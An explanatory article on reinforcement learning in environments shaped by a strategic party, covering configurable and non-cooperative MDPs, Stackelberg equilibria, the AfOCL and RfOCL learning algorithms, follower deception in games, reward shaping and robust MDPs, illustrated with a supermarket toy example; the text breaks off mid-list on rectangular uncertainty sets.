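# Reinforcement learning when a strategic party shapes the environment

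## Decision processes and the parties who can shape them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In one example from Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, researchers teach a robot to walk by rewarding it at each time step in proportion to its forward motion. Everything outside the agent is its environment. In the usual theory, the environment has no aims and responds to the agent's actions with fixed probabilities.

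In many real environments, someone with their own aims shapes what the agent encounters. A shop owner arranges the shelves to increase profit, an opponent in a board game responds to every move, and someone writing a web page can include text meant for the AI agent that will read it. Researchers describe such cases by combining reinforcement learning with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose.

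### A shop as a decision process

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

*Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a supermarket whose owner wants profit and whose customer wants to buy only necessities and leave quickly. A simplified version with invented numbers is enough to define the terms.

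The customer is the agent and has come for milk. The states are the door, the snacks, the sweets, the milk and the street outside. At the door the customer can take the main aisle or the side aisle, and everywhere else they can only walk on. Each minute in the shop gives a reward of −1, and the milk gives a reward of 10. A customer who passes the snacks or the sweets always gives in and buys something unneeded, which reduces the reward by another 1. The main aisle leads from the door past the snacks to the milk, with one minute spent at each. The side aisle leads straight to the milk, but a queue blocks it. Each minute the customer gets through with probability one quarter and otherwise stays at the door.

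A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and the return is the total reward over an episode, which here is one visit. With the policy "take the main aisle", the customer spends three minutes and buys one packet of crisps, so the return is 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. With "take the side aisle", they wait four minutes on average and need another minute to get the milk, so the expected return is 10 − 5 = 5, which makes the main aisle the better policy.

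A shop visit ends, so its return can be a plain sum of rewards. In a task that goes on indefinitely, that sum could be infinite, so the return is usually discounted to R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) writes the expected return as R(π, P), a function of the policy π and the transition model P. In an ordinary MDP, the agent chooses π and P is fixed. If another party can choose P, the agent's return depends on both parties' choices.

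### What the agent takes for granted

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* follows the rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. A person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. By this rule, a robot's own motors are part of its environment, and so are other people. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) pointed out the drawback of this view. If other agents can only be part of the environment, the model treats their behaviour as fixed.

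This assumes stationarity, meaning that the transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time. Kaelbling and colleagues state the assumption in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) and concede in a footnote that it may disappoint, since changing environments are one of the reasons for building learning systems. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020), the proofs that standard algorithms converge to the optimal values require stationarity. In the shop, for example, a learning customer uses many visits to estimate how long each aisle takes. If half of those visits took place before the owner moved the milk, the estimates may describe neither layout.

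The assumption can hold even if the owner has aims. If she arranged the shelves for profit ten years ago and has left them alone since, the customer faces an ordinary MDP and can learn it in the usual way. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), it is likewise correct to treat other agents as part of the environment as long as their behaviour is frozen, but incorrect for a training run in which all the agents are changing at once. The assumption can fail when the owner is able to respond to the customer.

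### When the owner has aims

In *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018) let a configurator, either the agent itself or an outside supervisor, choose the transition model from a set of possible ones to raise the agent's return. They also mention a supermarket, but in theirs the supervisor places the products to satisfy the customer as well as possible. Ramponi and colleagues later gave the configurator a separate reward, which makes the model a non-cooperative configurable MDP.

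Suppose the owner of the shop in the toy example can choose from three layouts and earns 1 on the milk and 2 on every unneeded purchase. The side aisle is the same in all three layouts.

| Layout | Customer's return by the main aisle | Customer's return by the side aisle | Route the customer takes | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk by the door | 8 | 5 | Main aisle | 1 |
| Milk behind the snacks | 6 | 5 | Main aisle | 3 |
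| Milk behind the snacks and the sweets | 4 | 5 | Side aisle | 1 |

The fourth column lists the customer's best response to each layout, which is the policy that maximises the customer's return under that layout. The owner is the leader because she commits first, and the customer is the follower, who sees the layout and then acts.

An owner who assumed that customers always keep to the main aisle would put both the snacks and the sweets in the way, expecting a profit of 5. She would get only 1, because the detour would be so long that customers would choose the queue instead. An owner who foresees this puts only the snacks in the way and earns 3. That outcome is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader makes the choice that is best for her given that the follower will best respond. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes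 it as one optimisation nested inside another. If p is a layout and f(p) is the customer's best response to it, the owner looks for the p that maximises V(f(p), p), where V is her expected return.

The definition does not cover the case where the follower is indifferent. If the queue thins out a little, so that the customer gets through with probability one third each minute, the side aisle also returns 6, the same as walking past the snacks. The customer is then indifferent between the routes, but the owner earns 3 from one and 1 from the other. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one breaks them against her. If ties go against the owner, all three layouts earn 1, so she gains nothing from being able to rearrange the shop. Ramponi and colleagues adopt the strong version, although they say their results hold for any deterministic tie-breaking rule.

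How far the two parties' interests conflict matters as much as who moves first. A game is zero-sum when one party's gain is the other's loss. An owner in a zero-sum game would want only to make the customer's visit as bad as possible, so she would choose the longest layout, which limits the customer's reward to 5. In a general-sum game, the two rewards may be related in any way. For example, the profit-seeking owner makes the customer worse off than a friendly one would (6 instead of 8), but only as far as doing so raises her profit.

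A customer who mistakes one kind of owner for the other can end up with a lower payoff. For example, a customer may have to choose a route before seeing the shelves. The side aisle guarantees 5 whatever the layout, while the main aisle guarantees only 4, so a customer who fears the worst takes the side aisle. Game theorists call that guaranteed 5 the customer's security level. But if the owner only wants profit and has put the milk behind the snacks, the cautious customer gets 5 when 6 was available.

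### Unknown, drifting or set by someone

A customer who does not find the milk where they expected it may be in one of three quite different situations.

They may not know the shop yet. Its layout is fixed, so whatever they learn on each further visit stays true. Sometimes the agent cannot gather that experience and has to plan with only a range of possible transition probabilities. Metelli and colleagues note that a common approach is to look for the policy that does best under the worst probabilities in that range. This is a precaution, and there need not be anyone who brings the worst case about.

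The shop may also change without anyone intending to affect the customer, as when deliveries come late or seasonal goods push the milk to another shelf. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) formalises this as a series of MDPs, each with a transition model and reward that apply until the next switching time. The switches depend only on time, not on the agent's past actions. What the agent has learned becomes outdated, so it has to notice the change and adapt. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) studies a single large, unexpected change.

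In the remaining situation, someone moved the milk on purpose, perhaps after watching where customers walk. Dinh, Mguni and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of adversary in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary*. An oblivious adversary, however hostile, makes its changes without regard to the agent's history, while a non-oblivious one reacts to that history. When an oblivious adversary alters only the rewards, there are learning algorithms whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. There is no such guarantee for non-oblivious adversaries in general. For example, an adversary could impose no further loss if the agent's first action is one particular action, and the maximum loss in every later round if it is any other. An agent that does not know the right action in advance may choose wrongly, and nothing it learns later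 can reduce its loss.

Knowing something about the adversary's aims can restore the guarantee. Dinh and colleagues assume a zero-sum adversary that learns well enough to do, on average in the long run, at least as well as its best single fixed choice. Against such an adversary, an existing algorithm, MDP-Expert, again approaches the performance of the best fixed policy, even when the comparison includes how the adversary would have reacted to that policy. The result is limited to settings where the transition model stays fixed and the agent sees the full loss function after every round. Still, it shows that a goal makes an environment more predictable as well as more dangerous, because an adversary pursuing its own interest has no reason to use the strange strategy in the counterexample.

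The three situations also call for different responses, and a remedy for one can backfire in another. If the shop drifts, it makes sense for the customer to relearn it after every change. But if the owner is watching, a customer who reliably relearns will reliably best respond, which lets the owner act as a leader and plan around those responses.

### Four questions to ask of any such case

"Someone shapes the environment" covers very different arrangements, and four questions bring out most of what separates them.

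1. Whose reward drives the change? The friendly supervisor, the profit-seeking owner and the purely hostile one each choose a different layout from the same three, and the customer's returns are 8, 6 and 5. Sometimes there is no such party at all and the "opponent" is an assumption that the agent's designer makes for safety's sake.

2. Who commits first? In the model of Ramponi and colleagues the configurator fixes the whole transition model before the episode begins, and the agent then plays its best response. Commitment can also come in small steps. In the games of *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) the leader picks an action in each state and the follower sees that action before answering. In other games, such as many stochastic games (MDPs with several players), both sides act at the same moment and neither can respond to the other's current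 move.

3. What can be changed, and how often? The shop owner can move shelves, which alters the transition model. She could also change prices, which alters the customer's reward, or put up misleading signs, which alters only what the customer sees. The adversary of Dinh and colleagues changes the losses in every round but can never touch the transitions. Cost matters too: Metelli and colleagues remark that modifying an environment is in general more expensive and more constrained than modifying a policy, which gives the agent some protection, at least where the environment consists of shelves and not of text or software.

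4. What does each side observe? An owner who doesn't know what customers want has to infer it from their behaviour. Ramponi and colleagues study one version in which the configurator sees only the agent's states and actions, and another in which it also receives a noisy reading of the agent's reward. On the agent's side the issue is whether it sees the configuration before it acts, and whether it knows that anyone is doing the configuring. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, put a further version of the question with a predator learning to catch its prey: should the predator assume that the prey is modelling the predator's strategy in turn? A customer who suspects as much of the owner has a reason to walk past the snacks less often than they would like, so as to influence where the milk will be next month.

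## A configurator with its own reward

The owner in the toy example knew how customers would respond to each layout, so she could calculate the best one. A real owner would have to try layouts and watch what customers do, losing some profit on each one that turns out badly. Ramponi and colleagues aimed to keep that loss small. Their model builds on two earlier ones, each of which leaves out part of the owner's problem.

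### Known responses and shared rewards

In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (2009), Zhang, Chen and Parkes considered an "interested party" who alters an agent's environment to serve her own goal. As Ramponi and colleagues describe it, this party already knows how the agent would best respond to any environment, so she can optimise the environment without having to learn anything. The framework is broader than that of Ramponi and colleagues in that the environment need not be an MDP.

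In the cooperative configurable MDP of Metelli and colleagues, the two parties share one reward, so a solution is the pair of policy and transition model with the highest return. In one of their test problems, a racing driver adjusts the car's stability and engine boost while learning to drive. Their algorithm, Safe Policy-Model Iteration, repeatedly mixes a little of a better policy into the current policy and a little of a better transition model into the current model. It chooses the amounts that maximize a lower bound on the improvement, which keeps the return from falling. The drawback is that it can stop at a pair that no small change improves, even though a better pair exists.

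This works because the two parties share a reward, so whatever raises one party's return raises the other's. Ramponi and colleagues point out that when the rewards differ, two parties who each pursue their own objective may never reach an equilibrium.

Metelli and colleagues also explain why they do not treat the supervisor as another player in the MDP. She acts once, before the episode starts, and the agent may not notice her. Ramponi and colleagues keep this timing but change the reward.

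### The formal model

A non-cooperative configurable MDP is a tuple (S, A, 𝒫, μ, r_c, r_o, H). S and A are the sets of states and actions, μ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and the horizon H is the number of steps in an episode. 𝒫 is a set of available transition models, which replaces the usual single model. The configurator's reward is r_c and the agent's is r_o (the "o" stands for opponent). Both rewards depend only on the state and lie between 0 and 1. V_c(π, p) and V_o(π, p) are the configurator's and the agent's expected returns when the agent follows policy π under transition model p.

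The configurator picks p from 𝒫, the agent plays its best response f(p), and the episode runs for H steps. As in the shop, the configurator wants the p that maximises V_c(f(p), p). The definition allows any relation between r_c and r_o. They can be identical, which gives the cooperative model, or exactly opposed, and for the opposed case Ramponi and colleagues identify the equilibrium with a robust policy.

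If several policies maximise V_o, the strong tie-breaking rule makes f(p) the one with the highest V_c. (The formula that Ramponi and colleagues print for the strong rule maximises V_o at this point, which could not break a tie. Their wording makes clear that they mean V_c.)

The strong rule seems to favor the configurator. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, give the usual justification that a leader can often win over an indifferent follower by changing her strategy slightly. A designer who controls rewards can do the same. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a proof in which the designer breaks the agent's indifference by spending a little unused budget on extra reward in the states she wants it to visit. But with a finite set of configurations, the strong rule is a substantive assumption,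 because the configurator may have no slightly different configuration to choose. The shop owner has only three layouts, so when a thinner queue leaves the customer indifferent, she cannot break the tie by making the walk past the snacks slightly shorter.

### Learning which configuration pays

Suppose 𝒫 contains M configurations, p₁ to p_M. The configurator knows all M transition models and its own reward, but not r_o, so it cannot compute the agent's best responses. It picks one configuration for each of K episodes. Let Vⁱ be its expected return when the agent best responds to pᵢ, V* the largest of these values, and Δᵢ = V* − Vⁱ the gap of pᵢ. The learning regret is the sum of the gaps of the configurations picked over the K episodes.

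This is a form of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. UCB1, a standard algorithm for this problem, scores each configuration by adding a bonus of H√(2 log k / Nᵢ) to its average return so far, where k is the current episode and Nᵢ is the number of times UCB1 has played configuration i. It then plays the configuration with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as Nᵢ rises but grows slowly while a configuration goes unplayed, because log k keeps increasing. UCB1 therefore eventually retries every configuration, however bad its returns have been. Its regret is of the order of H² Σ log(K)/Δᵢ, summed over the inferior configurations, which grows without limit as K increases.

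Such caution makes sense for a learner that has only averages of noisy returns, but the configurator also knows the transition models and its own reward. Once it knows the agent's policy in a configuration, it can calculate its expected return there exactly. It can learn that policy by observing the agent's actions.

### Learning from the agent's actions

The first algorithm of Ramponi and colleagues is Action-feedback Optimistic Configuration Learning (AfOCL). For every configuration, state and time step, it keeps a set of plausible actions, those the agent might take there. Each set initially contains all the actions. Every episode then has four stages.

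1. For each configuration, AfOCL works backwards from the last step to find the configurator's return if the agent always took the plausible action that suited the configurator best. In state s at step h this optimistic value is r_c(s) plus the largest expected optimistic value at step h + 1 that any plausible action leads to.
2. It also computes the UCB1 total for each configuration and keeps the lower of the two numbers.
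3. It plays the configuration for which that lower number is highest.
4. It watches the episode. Wherever the agent reached a state at a time step for the first time under this configuration, AfOCL reduces the plausible set to the one action it saw.

This can work quickly in the shop example if we set aside the UCB1 numbers and assume that the customer chooses an aisle once, on arrival. The owner's optimistic values are 1 for the milk by the door, 3 for the milk behind the snacks and 5 for the milk behind the snacks and the sweets. She starts with the longest layout, sees the customer join the queue and lowers its value to 1. Next she puts only the snacks in the way and sees the customer take the main aisle, which confirms the value of 3. She never needs to try the milk by the door, because it would earn her at most 1. Her total regret stays at the 2 she lost on the first visit.

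In general, the expected regret of AfOCL is at most of the order of

min { H² Σ log(K)/Δᵢ , M H³ S² ρ },

where S now stands for the number of states. The first term is the regret of UCB1 and the second does not depend on K at all. The gaps Δᵢ are missing from the second term as well, which Ramponi and colleagues call surprising. The reason is that AfOCL needs to see each relevant state only once. It can disregard states that the agent reaches too rarely to affect the comparison, and the smaller the gap, the fewer states it can disregard. The number of episodes it spends on an inferior configuration therefore grows like 1/Δᵢ. Each of those episodes costs Δᵢ, so the gap cancels out. A bandit algorithm that has to average out noise needs a number of trials that grows like 1/Δᵢ², and there one factor of 1/Δᵢ remains in the regret.

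The factor ρ matters only if the agent randomises. AfOCL stores the first action it sees and assumes the agent always takes it. Under the strong rule this does not distort the configurator's return, because an agent that breaks ties in the configurator's favour mixes only actions that are equally good for both parties. But it can change how often the agent would reach each state. ρ measures this mismatch as the expected value of the largest ratio of how often the stored policy reaches a state to how often the real one does. It is 1 for a deterministic agent and never more than SH.

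The bound is very loose. For a gridworld with nine states, a horizon of 10 and ten configurations, M H³ S² is 810,000. Over 2,000 episodes of ten steps, even a configurator that always made the worst choice could have a regret of at most 20,000. The theorem shows that the regret stops growing but gives little idea of when.

### Learning from the agent's rewards as well

AfOCL doesn't use what it has seen the agent do in one configuration in its estimates for another, which is why M appears in the bound. But the same r_o drives the agent's behaviour in every configuration, so a configurator that knew r_o could compute every best response without playing any episodes.

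Reward-feedback Optimistic Configuration Learning (RfOCL) uses this. The configurator also receives a noisy reading of the agent's reward in each state the agent visits. Ramponi and colleagues suggest that such readings could come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. RfOCL adds three steps.

1. It pools the readings for each state across all configurations and builds a confidence interval around their average. The interval narrows as the readings accumulate.
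2. For each configuration it uses the upper and lower ends of these intervals to compute an upper and a lower estimate of every action's Q-value. The Q-value is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.
3. It drops an action from the plausible set if the action's upper estimate is below the lower estimate of some other action in the same state. The agent would never choose it.

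RfOCL can therefore rule out a configuration it has never played. Where it has already observed the agent's action, it uses that action, as AfOCL does.

The AfOCL bound still applies, and under one further assumption so does a bound without M. The assumption is that there is a number ε > 0 such that in every configuration, at some time step, the best-responding agent is in any given state with probability at least ε. The regret is then at most of the order of K₀Δ + π²/3, where Δ is the largest gap and K₀ is the smallest whole number that satisfies

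K₀ ≥ 1 + (1/ε) · [ H²S² log(2SHK₀²)/Δ_Q² + √(½(K₀ − 1) log(SHK₀²)) ].

Δ_Q is the smallest positive difference between the Q-value of the agent's best action and that of another action. If the agent only slightly prefers one route to another, Δ_Q is small, and RfOCL needs many readings to determine which route the agent will take.

The toy shop violates the assumption because customers who best respond never walk past the sweets, so the owner never observes how much they dislike doing so. Ramponi and colleagues note in a footnote that the configurator can make the assumption hold, since it controls the transitions. The owner would have to arrange the shop so that every customer has some chance of ending up at every shelf, which could cost the owner money.

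### How the algorithms performed

Ramponi and colleagues tested both algorithms against UCB1 in small simulated problems. In the main one, the agent must cross a 3 × 3 grid as quickly as possible, and the configurator earns 1 for every step the agent spends in the central cell. An obstacle there makes the agent's move towards the exit fail with probability p, and each configuration sets a different value of p. A higher p keeps the agent in the centre longer, but, as in the shop, raising it too far drives the agent away. By a rough count that ignores other failed moves, the straight route takes 1 + 1/(1 − p) steps on average and the way round takes four, so the agent starts to avoid the centre once p exceeds about two thirds.

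| Problem | Configurations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, agent randomises among its best policies | 10 and 30 | The regret of both algorithms levelled off, while that of UCB1 kept growing. RfOCL stopped choosing inferior configurations in under 500 episodes. |
| Gridworld, some states out of the agent's reach | 3 | AfOCL and RfOCL performed almost identically, and clearly better than UCB1. |
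| Gridworld, deterministic agent | 10, 30, 100 and 200 | RfOCL levelled off every time. With more than 100 configurations, AfOCL had not done so after 5,000 episodes. |
| Student and teacher | 40, 60 and 100 | Both had much lower regret than UCB1, and the lead of RfOCL over AfOCL widened with the number of configurations. |
| Market | 10 | Both beat UCB1 and performed similarly to each other. RfOCL was approaching constant regret by the end. |

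In the student-teacher problem, a student decides at each of ten steps whether to answer an exercise. If the student answers, the student's reward is the level of correctness and the teacher's is the hardness of the exercise. If the student refuses, both get a reward of −1, and the next exercise is easier with probability 0.7. Each configuration is a different rule for which exercise follows an answer. The student refuses exercises that are too hard, so the teacher faces a trade-off similar to the one in the gridworld.

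The market is a simulated version of the supermarket, with 16 cells and a horizon of 15. The customer tries to finish quickly, losing 1 per step but getting 0.9 of it back when they pass a product they want. The owner earns 1 whenever the customer passes any product. The products stay in place, and each configuration is a random set of transitions between cells, which amounts to shuffling the shelves.

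These results match the theory where it makes a prediction. RfOCL has an advantage when there are many configurations and the agent visits every state, but loses it when the agent doesn't visit every state. The result for more than 100 configurations also shows the limits of a "bounded" regret guarantee, because the bound for AfOCL grows with M and 5,000 episodes were not enough to reach it, even on a grid of nine cells. The experiments provide little evidence about how either algorithm would cope with a less ideal agent, because the simulated agent always played a true best response.

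### An agent that errs or varies

The guarantees depend on the agent best responding from the first episode in each new configuration. An agent that is still learning the layout or occasionally makes mistakes does not do this, and AfOCL has no step for correcting a wrong inference about the agent's response. Suppose the customer is distracted on their first visit to the layout with the milk behind the snacks and joins the queue. AfOCL stores that action, values the layout at 1 instead of 3 and may never try it again. The UCB1 number does not correct this, because the algorithm always uses the lower of the two values. The owner could lose 2 per visit from then on, whereas plain UCB1 would eventually try the layout again.

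In an appendix, Ramponi and colleagues consider an agent that may switch between best responses from one episode to the next. They call it adversarial, although it plays only policies that are optimal for itself and satisfy the strong rule. The AfOCL bound still holds if all of these policies can reach the same states. Without that condition, the agent can play an action once and never again, which leaves AfOCL with a stored policy that leads to states the agent no longer visits. For RfOCL, the minimum probability ε has to hold under each of the agent's best responses. Ramponi and colleagues expect that an agent that breaks these conditions would need a different algorithm, which they leave to future work.

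### An agent that pretends

A more serious difficulty arises when an agent deliberately departs from its best response. A customer who knows how the owner learns could join the queue when she puts the milk behind the snacks, although walking past the snacks would be worth 6 to them and the queue only 5. The owner would conclude that snacks drive customers away, and all three layouts would appear to earn her 1. If she then puts the milk by the door, the customer gets 8 on every visit, gaining 2 each time after giving up 1 once. Against AfOCL, the customer would not have to repeat the deception, because the algorithm stores only the first action.

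Birmpas and colleagues worked out how far such pretence can go. They study games in which the leader commits to a probability for each of her actions, learns about the follower by observing his responses or his payoffs, and then settles on what looks like the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The follower behaves throughout as if he had different payoffs. In their example, each side has two options. The leader gets 1 if both choose their first option and 0 otherwise. The follower's first option gives him 1 if the leader chooses her second option and 0 if she chooses her first. His second option always gives him α, which is between 0 and 1.

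The leader plays her first option with probability x. An honest follower's first option is worth 1 − x to him and his second is worth α, so he chooses the first as long as 1 − x is at least α. The leader therefore sets x = 1 − α, which leaves him with α. With α = 0.1, she gets 0.9 and he gets 0.1. If he instead acts as though his second option were worth 1, he appears willing to choose the first only if x = 0, and the leader sees no way to earn anything. If she settles on x = 0, he gets 1 and she gets 0.

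The "if" matters because a leader who expects to earn nothing from any strategy has no particular reason to choose x = 0, just as the deceived shop owner has no particular reason to put the milk by the door. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can solve this problem by finding false payoffs that make the outcome he wants the only equilibrium, while giving up an arbitrarily small amount of his own payoff. He can compute the best false payoffs in polynomial time, so the computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the game. However, he cannot push the leader below her security level, which in the shop is the 1 that the owner earns on the milk.

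These proofs apply to finite games in which the leader can randomise, not to configurable MDPs, and they require the follower to know the leader's payoffs. The lesson still applies to both learning algorithms, because both treat their observations as genuine. RfOCL's reward readings would not protect it if they came from inverse reinforcement learning, because the follower could distort the inferred reward by faking its behaviour.

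A leader who expects deception can plan for it. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the follower is one of several known types and may imitate another. The leader announces in advance how she will treat each type. She chooses this policy knowing that the follower, whatever his type, will imitate whichever type serves him best.

Whether it is then worth trying to learn depends on the game. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) start from a result about pricing that they call the No Learning Theorem. A seller repeatedly meets the same buyer and does not know what the buyer is willing to pay. If the buyer is patient and strategic, no scheme for adjusting the price earns the seller more than charging the best single-round price every time, because any attempt to learn from purchases gives the buyer a reason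 to hold back. Albert and colleagues note that most algorithms for learning in Stackelberg games avoid this problem by assuming that the follower best responds in each round without regard for later ones. Ramponi and colleagues make the same assumption.

They then argue that pricing is an exception. If the payoffs are random, the probability that a leader can profit from what she learns approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, even against a fully strategic follower. This result has three caveats.

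- The leader needs to know how likely each type is. Albert and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Balseiro and co-authors, in which a leader who wants the best worst-case outcome gains nothing from adapting.
- She has to commit to her whole plan for using what she learns. Otherwise a "ratchet effect" sets in: a worker who expects good output to bring higher targets produces less. An owner who simply runs AfOCL has made no such commitment.
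- Real shops and websites are not random games, and many of them look rather like pricing.

The assumption that the agent best-responds can also fail in the configurator's favour. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower learns which action to take with a UCB algorithm. The leader first raises one action's average reward, then switches to a strategy that exploits the follower's continued preference for it. For a certain class of games, she provably earns more in total than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium would give her. A shop could do the same by keeping the milk by the door until customers walk there out of habit, then moving it. Regret measured against the Stackelberg return can therefore understate what a configurator facing a learner could have earned.

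### Costs, budgets and other things to redesign

Ramponi and colleagues let the configurator switch between configurations for free. They acknowledge this omission and say that including the cost would make the problem resemble a bandit with switching costs. An owner who has to pay to move the shelves might reasonably keep a mediocre layout. The set of configurations is also finite, so a continuous quantity such as the strength of the obstacle has to be represented by a list of values. A finer list comes closer to the best value but raises M, which increases both the AfOCL bound and the computation per episode, since both algorithms recompute an optimistic value for every configuration in each episode.

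Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process*, use adjustable parameters instead of a list. Their designer is a regulator who can change rewards, transitions or both, and who wants to account for the costs and benefits that an agent's actions have for others. The method alternates between predicting the agent's reaction by solving its MDP and updating the parameters based on that prediction. To make the prediction, the regulator has to know what the agent wants, as in the environment design of 2009.

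Adjusting parameters gradually is difficult because an exact best response can jump from one route to another when a parameter changes slightly, and the designer's return jumps with it. Chen and colleagues model the agent with entropy regularisation, which rewards it for keeping some randomness in its choices. Its policy then shifts gradually as the parameters change, so small adjustments help show which direction improves the designer's return. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024) treats this design problem as a special case of one in which a random context also affects the agent's MDP.

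A designer who cannot change the transitions may still be able to add to the agent's reward. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) give the example of a navigation app that offers drivers coupons for trying less-used roads. The leader, whom they call the principal, attaches non-negative bonuses to states and actions, up to a total budget B. The agent then maximises the sum of its own reward and the bonuses.

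In one example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the principal has a budget of 1 for bonus rewards and the agent chooses among several paths. Without a bonus, the agent takes a path worth 8 to itself and 2 to the principal. The principal's favourite path is worth 5 to her but only 6 to the agent, so she would need to add a bonus of 2, which exceeds her budget. Another path is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to her. A bonus of 1 makes the agent indifferent between this path and its original choice, and if it breaks the tie in her favour, she gets 3.5. Ben-Porat and colleagues acknowledge that breaking ties this way comes "with loss of generality", and they describe a remedy in an appendix.

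The agent ends up with 8 either way. A non-negative bonus cannot leave a best-responding agent worse off, because the agent can ignore the offer. Control over transitions can leave the agent worse off, as when the shop owner moves the milk and lowers the customer's return from 8 to 6, a loss the customer cannot recover.

Finding the best bonuses is hard even for a principal who knows the agent's reward. Suppose chance leads the agent into one of many situations, each with an action the principal wants it to take. The value of that action to her and the bonus needed to induce it vary between situations, and with a limited budget she must choose where to offer bonuses. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. The general task is therefore NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known and most researchers doubt that one exists.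 Ben-Porat and colleagues found efficient approximations for two kinds of MDP. If each state can be reached from only one other state, as in a tree, their algorithm STAR achieves what the principal could have achieved with budget B, but uses slightly more than B. If each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and the horizon is finite, their algorithm DFAR comes within a small margin of the optimum for budget B, also using slightly more than B.

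In Lu, Hassibi and colleagues (2025), *Learn to Change the World*, the agent itself does the configuring. For example, a robot that has to cross a fast river can place stepping stones before it sets out, though the current may wash them away. Lu and colleagues model this with two MDPs. In the lower one, the robot moves through the river. In the upper one, each state is an entire transition model of the lower MDP, and each action is an attempt to change that model, with an uncertain result and a cost. The reward for an attempt is the robot's best expected return under the resulting transition model, minus the cost. If the set of transition models is finite, the agent can solve the lower MDP for each of them and use the results to solve the upper one.

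In a variant, nature also changes the transition model between episodes, as when a road deteriorates without maintenance, and the agent has a fixed budget for repairs. Lu and colleagues assume in this variant that the cost of a change rises exponentially with its size, so large changes soon exceed the budget. In *Adaptive Agent Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2026), the agent chooses the transition model of its own internal states rather than that of the environment. It uses these states to keep track of what it has observed.

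## An environment assumed to be the worst possible

A customer who knows what the shop owner wants can work out where she will put the milk. Often an agent doesn't know what the configurator wants. It may not even know whether there is one, and may have only a range of environments it could meet. The standard model for planning against the worst environment in that range is the robust Markov decision process (robust MDP). The cautious customer who took the side aisle for its guaranteed 5 was reasoning this way.

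### The best return an agent can guarantee

The range of environments is the uncertainty set, written 𝒫 like the configurator's list of options. A policy π has a return R(π, P) under each transition model P in the set, and the smallest of these is its worst-case return. A robust policy solves

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ].

The formula describes a game in which the agent announces its policy and an adversary, often called "nature", then picks the transition model that is worst for the agent. This adversary is usually imaginary. Grand-Clément explains that applications typically start from an estimate of the transition probabilities and let 𝒫 contain every model within a chosen distance of it.

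The robust policy's guarantee depends on the set containing the true transition model. Suppose an engineer builds the set from random samples, using a method that captures the true model with probability 95%. Then, with at least that probability, the policy earns at least its worst-case return over the set when it runs in the real environment. A larger set is more likely to contain the true model but lowers the guaranteed return.

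An invented example with a single decision shows how the calculation works. A robot comes to a fork and goes left or right. It then either succeeds, for a return of 1, or fails, for a return of 0. The environment has two possible configurations, with these chances of success:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Configuration 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the robot has to settle on a policy before it knows the configuration, "always left" guarantees a success probability of 0.3 and "always right" guarantees 0.2. It can do better by choosing at random. If it goes left with probability x, it succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.7x in configuration 1 and 0.8 − 0.5x in configuration 2. The first probability rises with x and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. This happens at x = ½, which guarantees 0.55.

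In an ordinary MDP the agent never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Here a coin toss raises the guarantee from 0.3 to 0.55. The adversary knows the robot will toss a coin but must choose the configuration without knowing the result.

### Choosing the worst case state by state

With one decision and two configurations, it is easy to list all the cases. In a larger problem, finding the worst transition model for even a single given policy could mean searching a huge set. The search becomes manageable if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states. The adversary's task is then itself an MDP, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP. It has the same states as the original, its actions in each state are the transition probabilities available there, and its reward is the agent's reward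 with the sign reversed. Standard MDP algorithms can therefore find the worst transition model for that policy.

This independence is called rectangularity, because in a rectangle any permitted horizontal coordinate can go with any permitted vertical one. It has a stronger and a weaker form.

- An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it contains every combination of one permitted choice per state. Within a state, the probabilities for different actions may still be tied together.
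- It is sa-rectangular if it contains every combination of one permitted choice per state and action.

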